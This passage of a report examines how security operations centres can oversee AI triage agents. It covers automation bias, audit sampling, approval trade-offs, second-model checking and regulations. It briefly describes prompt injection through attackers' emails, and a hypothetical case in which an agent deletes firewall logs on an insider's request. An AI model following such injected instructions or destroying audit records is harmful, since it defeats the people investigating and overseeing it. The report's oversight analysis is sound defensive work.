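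Planted errors could continue this practice during normal work. Injecting attacks into a SOC is already feasible. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) built a tool that generates synthetic attacks and inserts them into a working SOC to measure how well it detects and investigates them. They tried the method in an experiment with 124 students. Kersten and colleagues inserted attacks by replaying recorded attack traffic, changing the times and target addresses to fit the customer's network.

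An injected attack doesn't necessarily test the analyst, because if the agent correctly labels it malicious, the analyst only has to agree. To test over-reliance, the SOC also has to change the agent's verdict, as Bono did in Microsoft's trial. That trial did not test whether repeated exposure to planted errors reduces over-reliance.

Planting test attacks among the alerts may help reviewers, because it makes attacks less rare and can come with immediate feedback. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 closed alerts that contain one real attack. Adding ten planted attacks raises the rate to about 1%, the level at which Sawyer and Hancock's participants did worst. Reaching 5% takes about 52 planted attacks in total. At five minutes per alert, those 52 add a little over four hours to an 83-hour job, so a SOC that has time for the review also has time for them.

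The larger risks of planting errors are to trust, as Bainbridge warned, and to safety. A SOC would have to reveal each planted error before anyone locks a real employee's account because of it. The planted attacks would also be ones the SOC already knows about, so practicing on them might not help analysts catch attacks that really fool the agent.

### Evidence and costs compared

Hiding the verdict is the only measure with direct support from tests of professional analysts facing verdicts the researchers knew were wrong, and the difference in email order weakens even that comparison. Microsoft's trial always showed analysts an explanation with the verdict, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanations. None of the studies of confidence scores, answering before seeing the AI's answer, evidence tools, training or repeated planted errors measured how many wrong AI verdicts working analysts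 caught.

| Remedy | Strongest evidence | Who took part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the verdict | 17% of planted attacks missed, compared with 46% when analysts saw a wrong verdict (Bono) | 108 professional analysts in the two groups | More time and many more false alarms |
| Explanations | Higher accuracy, but people held on to fewer right answers when the AI was wrong (Nguyen and colleagues) | 57 people with AI experience | Reading time, and a risk of more over-reliance |
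| Calibrated confidence scores | Far fewer misses with a lower cutoff (Chowdhury and Tanvir) | Nobody; a simulation with fixed rules | Labelled alerts for calibration, and more false alarms at the lower cutoff |
| Answering first, or other forcing designs | Following wrong advice fell from 64% to 48% (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 people recruited online | From 30 seconds to a full investigation per alert |
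| Evidence without a verdict | More complete investigations, and fewer steps for attacks (Kersten and colleagues) | Four junior analysts, compared with five others | Building the tool, and extra work on simple alerts |
| Training with feedback | Reliance closer to a phishing detector's real accuracy (Chen and colleagues) | Experiment participants judging emails | Staff time, and realistic wrong verdicts to practise on |
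| Repeated planted errors | No direct test of whether they reduce over-reliance | Nobody, as a remedy | A few hours per 1,000 alerts, and possible loss of trust |

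## What does effective oversight of AI triage require?

Many SOCs require a person to review every verdict before closing an alert. This review protects an organisation only if the reviewers sometimes change the outcome, and usually for the better.

### What a sign-off adds

Douer and Meyer had students inspect factory items with help from a red or green light, and measured how much the students contributed to the results. They separate role responsibility, the duty an organisation gives someone, from causal responsibility, the share of the outcome that comes from that person's own judgement. An analyst who has to sign every verdict has full role responsibility for the queue but may have almost no causal responsibility.

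Their formula is:

causal responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the analyst's decision and Y is the machine's verdict. The entropy H(X) measures how hard the decisions are to predict, and H(X|Y) measures how hard they are to predict when the machine's verdicts are known. If the analyst always follows the machine, every decision can be predicted from the verdict, so the ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is 0. The ratio is 1 if the decisions have no connection with the verdicts.

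Suppose a system labels 100 of 1,000 alerts malicious. An analyst signs off all 1,000, overruling ten of the "malicious" verdicts and none of the "harmless" ones. The analyst calls 9% of the alerts malicious, which gives an entropy of 0.436 bits. For someone who knows the system's verdicts, the analyst's decisions are uncertain only for the 100 flagged alerts, and the average entropy across all 1,000 falls to 0.047 bits. The analyst's causal responsibility is 0.047/0.436, or about 11%. All of it comes from dismissing alarms, so the analyst's sign-off caught no attacks that the system had missed.

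The table compares what students contributed in the experiment with what they would have contributed if they had used the light as well as possible.

| Student's own ability | Quality of the light | Best use of the light | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Good | 47% | 60% |

Weak students with a good light contributed nearly four times as much as they should have, and did worse than the light alone. The measure shows how much people change the outcome, not whether they improve it, so an analyst who tossed a coin for every alert would score 100%. A SOC should therefore not try to raise the figure, but a figure near zero probably means that an approval step is a formality.

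The students could tell when they were contributing less. On a seven-point scale, the weak students rated their own contribution at 4.3 with the poor light and 2.5 with the good one. But unlike most analysts, they saw after each item whether they had been right.

The system's settings also affect how much is left for a person to do. Douer and Meyer's model predicts that a weak judge's best contribution rises from 12% to 73% if designers tune the good light to flag almost anything that might be a defect. The light then catches 99.6% of defects, but about half of its warnings are false, and someone has to sort them from the real ones. In a SOC, the same tuning would give analysts more to decide about escalated alerts. It would add little to their role in reviewing closed alerts, because those verdicts would be right even more often and analysts would have even less reason to disagree.

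If an analyst's approval has so little effect on the result, it is unfair to hold that analyst mainly responsible for a missed attack. Whoever chose the system and set its thresholds and permissions had more influence.

### Approving, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

People can approve an action before it happens, interrupt it, or review it afterwards and undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in five countries. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it recommends human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. In a later statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also asks for ways to halt agents and for actions that people can audit and, where necessary, reverse.

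The cost of a mistake is only half of the calculation, because an intruder can keep working while the software waits for approval. Asking first is better than acting at once if:

q × h × W > (1 − q) × d × t

Here q is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, h is the chance that the approver notices, and W is the harm a wrong action does. A real intruder does damage d per minute, and approval takes t minutes.

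Suppose an agent proposes isolating a server. One in ten of these proposals is wrong, and an approver would catch 80% of the wrong ones. A needless isolation costs $20,000, and an intruder does $100 of damage a minute. On average, requiring approval saves $1,600 per proposal and costs $90 for each minute of waiting, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than about 18 minutes. A SOC with these figures might sensibly require approval during the day, when an analyst answers in five minutes, and let the agent act first at night, when the person on call takes 40.

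For an ordinary employee's account, a needless lock might cost only $50. Approval then saves $4, which doesn't justify even a three-second delay. The formula leaves out the approver's time and the real attacks an approver might wrongly dismiss, and both make approval less attractive.

| Action | How easily people can undo it | Urgency | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Easily, but only if someone notices the mistake | Low | Automatic closure with regular audits |
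| Locking an employee's account | In minutes | High | Act first, tell an analyst, and make unlocking quick |
| Locking an account that runs an essential service | In minutes, but the harm may be immediate | High | Approval from someone who is always on call |
| Isolating an important server | Slowly, and some work may be lost | High | Approval with a time limit, and an agreed default if nobody answers |
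| Deleting emails or records | Not at all without a copy | Usually low | Approval, or quarantine in place of deletion |

Judging by the last row, an easy improvement would be to have the agent move suspicious emails to quarantine. A person can restore them later, so the SOC no longer needs to approve each move.

An analyst can reopen a wrongly closed alert for as long as the logs exist, but may not notice the mistake. An employee whose account the system wrongly locks will phone the help desk within minutes, but no such call follows when the system wrongly closes an alert about an intruder. Analyst approval is also least effective for closures, because analysts rarely dispute "harmless" verdicts. A SOC therefore has to organise its own review of closed alerts.

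A person can interrupt an automated action only if they are watching and have enough time to react. Bainbridge doubted that people could watch an uneventful process for long, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a US government workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. The power to interrupt is probably more useful for switching off the whole system than for stopping individual actions. If a bad update makes an agent unreliable, the SOC can stop it from closing alerts and send those alerts to people.

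If an AI agent had been closing 900 alerts a day, switching it off would leave analysts with 75 more hours of triage a day, at five minutes per alert. Without a plan for which alerts to read first, a manager may hesitate to switch it off.

### How many closed alerts should people check?

An audit of closed alerts can show that attacks among them are rare, but never that there are none. Suppose auditors check n closed alerts at random and find no attacks. If a fraction r of the closed alerts are attacks and auditors recognise a fraction h of the attacks they see, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − rh)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that r is below some limit, the SOC needs enough checks for this chance to be no more than 5% at the limit:

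n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rh)

The table uses a limit of 1 in 1,000. It compares perfect auditors with auditors who recognise attacks at the rates found in Microsoft's phishing trial.

| Auditors | Share of attacks they recognise | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | About 3,000 |
| Can't see the verdict | 83% | About 3,600 |
| Can see the verdict | 54% | About 5,550 |

Hiding the verdict saves nearly 2,000 checks but may not save time, because analysts who can't see it work more slowly and raise more false alarms. At the phishing trial's rates, and if each false alarm took ten minutes to resolve, the audit would take about 355 hours with the verdict hidden and about 295 with it visible.

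Auditors should still judge without seeing the agent's verdict, because the calculation depends on an accurate catch rate. If analysts came to trust the agent more and their catch rate fell from 54% to 30%, the audit would need about 10,000 checks, and a SOC that stopped at 5,550 would report more confidence than its audit supported. Hiding the verdict prevents it from influencing auditors. Once they have recorded an answer, they can look at the agent's evidence, which should also make disagreements quicker to settle.

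The SOC needs its own estimate of its auditors' catch rate, which it can get by mixing known attacks into the sample. If the auditors recognise 42 of 50, their true rate is probably between 71% and 92%. At 71%, the audit would need about 4,200 checks, and even that could be too few because real misses may be harder to recognise than planted ones.

Finding one miss doesn't mean the system has failed, but it raises the number of checks needed. With perfect auditors, the SOC would need about 4,750 checks with only one miss to support the same limit. It can't discard the sample and keep drawing new ones until one has no misses, because even a bad system will eventually pass that way.

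The limit also has to reflect how rare attacks are in the queue. In the large operation that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about one alert in 10,000 was linked to an attack. A system that closed every alert there would easily meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 while missing every attack. For a system to catch at least 90% of the attacks in that queue, fewer than about one in 100,000 of the alerts it closes can be an attack. To show this, the SOC would have to check about 300,000 closed alerts and find no attacks, which would take about 25,000 hours.

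Measuring recall takes much less work with staged attacks than with the random audit. If the system catches 29 out of 29 staged attacks, the SOC can be 95% confident that the system catches more than 90% of similar attacks. The random audit is still necessary because it can find missed attacks of kinds that nobody thought to stage.

### Where to look, and when to look again

Most of a purely random sample will be common types of alert. If cloud-storage alerts make up 1% of closed alerts, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about 30 of them. Even if none of those 30 is an attack, almost one in ten of all closed cloud-storage alerts could still be one. If analysts checked 300 and found no attacks, that upper limit would fall to about 1%.

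Sophos samples every category of alert that its software would close. A SOC could also sample more heavily from the categories where a miss would do the most harm, such as alerts about administrators' accounts. To estimate the overall miss rate, it would then have to weight each category's miss rate by its share of the closed alerts, or the rare categories would distort the result.

An audit's findings apply only to the version of the system that was audited. After an update, the SOC can run the new version on alerts that auditors have already judged. If it changes 60 verdicts out of 3,000, a person can examine those 60 in an afternoon. This is a good way to catch old mistakes that have returned, but it won't show how the new version handles an attack that wasn't in the sample.

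Checking some closed alerts every day can reveal a harmful update sooner than a quarterly audit, which might not start for months. Suppose auditors check 100 closed alerts a day and recognise 83% of the attacks among them. If an update raises the share of attacks among closed alerts to 1 in 200, the auditors will have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack within about a week.

Attackers can also change the system's behaviour without any update, because they write some of the text it reads. An agent that triages phishing has to read the attacker's email, and a language model may treat part of that email as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance warns of this attack, known as prompt injection, and says agents can also pick up harmful instructions from outside sources such as web searches.

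An audit can estimate the rate of ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who finds something the agent reliably accepts can use it again. This weakens any assurance based on an average miss rate, and a clean audit from last month offers little protection against a method discovered since. Auditors should therefore sample alerts that contain text from outsiders separately, and check the original records rather than the agent's summary.

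Limiting what the agent can do also limits the damage it can cause. In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, an organisation gives an agent wide access to computers so that it can install updates. An insider asks it to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. A triage agent needs to read logs but not change them. If it can't delete records or alter the audit sample, people can at least investigate its mistakes afterwards.

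### Can a second AI check the first?

Software can recheck every closed alert, which no team would have time to do by hand, but it is less certain that it would detect the mistakes. The closest evidence comes from a study of code auditing, in which language models looked for flaws in computer programs using notes from a scanning tool.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested 11 model configurations on pairs of program functions, one version with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The models also received notes listing risky operations and the safety checks that protected them. The researchers falsified some of these notes, with either a false assurance that the flawed version had the missing check or a false alarm that the repaired version lacked one. The models could detect either falsehood by reading the code. The table shows the results for one model, deepseek-chat.

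| | False assurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with true notes about the same operations | 75% | 67% |
| Correct with the false notes | 64% | 79% |
| Answers that disputed the false note | 28% | 80% |
| False claims rejected when told to check each one | 76% | 79% |

False alarms helped this model, apparently because they prompted it to search for the supposedly missing check, which it then found. False assurances seem to have led it to stop searching. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected most of the false assurances too, so it could usually recognise them. Similarly, in the phishing trial, a false "not malicious" verdict misled analysts far more clearly than a false "malicious" one.

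Of the seven models tested later, four detected significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 models. Some models seemed immune to false assurances mainly because they called nearly everything flawed, which would also make them poor checkers.

Telling a model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first set of programs, but the gain in a new set was about 8 points and could have been due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the note didn't help. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. One request checked each claim against the code, and a second judged the program with the rejected claims marked as false. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on new programs with false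 assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The study concerns code, which contained everything needed to disprove a claim. Judging an alert may require a log that nobody collected or knowledge of an employee's travel plans. The researchers also ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, so they might do better with more. The study is still a good reason not to give a checking model the triage agent's verdict and ask whether it agrees. The checker should start from the original alert and search for evidence itself. AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' system, does part of this by hiding the first agent's reasoning from the agent that looks for gaps.

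Suppose an agent has closed 9,410 alerts, five of them attacks, as in the earlier example. A checker that normally catches 95% of attacks would find nearly all five if its mistakes were independent of the agent's. But the attacks the agent missed are probably harder to detect than average, and both systems may be using the same out-of-date list of VPN addresses. If the checker finds three of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts, analysts would need 16 hours to review the roughly 190 flagged alerts, compared with 784 hours to review all the closed ones.

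On these assumptions, a second AI is well worth using to choose alerts for people to read. It can't replace the random audit, because both systems cleared the two remaining attacks. If people read only the alerts on which the systems disagree, they won't learn how many mistakes the systems share.

### Will analysts still be able to check?

Effective oversight relies on people who can recognise an attack without help. If Bainbridge is right that people lose skills they don't practise, automation could erode that ability.

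The evidence for skill loss in SOCs is indirect. In the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled, people who did worse after the automation failed may have lost skill or just lost track of the situation. The junior analysts' better results in the phishing trial may mean that recent practice matters. Liu and Gao cite research on office work in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. None of these studies followed analysts for a year or two after an agent took over their queue.

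A SOC can check for this problem by measuring its analysts' unaided accuracy before it deploys the agent. If twelve analysts each judged 40 staged alerts without help, and another 40 a year later, the team would probably notice a ten-point fall in accuracy. Without the first measurement, the team couldn't tell whether a low score in the second test reflected a decline.

Auditing could also help analysts maintain their skills, because an auditor who can't see the AI's verdict has to investigate the alert from the beginning. If those twelve analysts shared 3,600 checks a month, each would do about 15 a working day, which would take 75 minutes at five minutes per alert. The SOC would also have to tell them which of the staged attacks they had missed. New recruits probably need more than this, since they have no earlier experience to maintain.

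### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

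Most SOC tools probably fall outside these rules, including triage systems at power companies. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. But according to recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding.

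Some products are harder to classify. Software that detects intruders but also shuts down pumps for safety reasons is not solely for cybersecurity. The list of high-risk uses also covers systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, so a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats might also be high-risk.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products or serving as their safety components, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to VdA, a Portuguese law firm.

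Even where Article 14 applies, a provider could follow its wording without making oversight much more effective, because awareness is a weak defence against automation bias. The analysts in the phishing trial knew the agent's error rates, but its false "not malicious" verdicts still misled them. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many of a system's mistakes its overseers should catch, so an organisation that wants to know how many its own overseers catch has to test them.

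The main document in the United States is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025). It is still a draft, and following it will be voluntary. It sets out how organisations could apply the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cybersecurity framework to AI. One of its three areas, "Defend", includes using AI to sift alerts and automate responses. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues warn that AI can give confident wrong answers and that attackers can manipulate it, and they tell organisations to keep evaluating whether the technology is mature enough for their needs.

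The project is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". NIST held three more working sessions in spring 2026 and was still reviewing comments in mid-November, so SOCs don't yet have a finished American standard for AI triage. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to update its advice on responding to incidents, including those in which an agent causes harm without any attacker.

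Australia has more specific rules for its own government. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum statements whole AI lifecycle* tells agencies to keep a person either "in the loop", approving actions, or "on the loop", supervising them. It also calls for human review at key stages and a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

The joint guidance on agents, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), has the widest backing. It lists six supporting agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. This is advice rather than law, but it is stricter than current practice in many SOCs.

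Closing security alerts is hard to call low-risk in general, because one wrong closure can let an intruder stay. A SOC could reasonably apply the advice to each type of alert instead. Closing repeated warnings about an old copy of Java is low-risk if other defences protect the computer, but closing an alert about a new administrator account is not, even if the agent is right just as often. The Australian Signals Directorate takes a similar approach in its later statement. It calls agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to give agents more autonomy only as the evidence for them improves.
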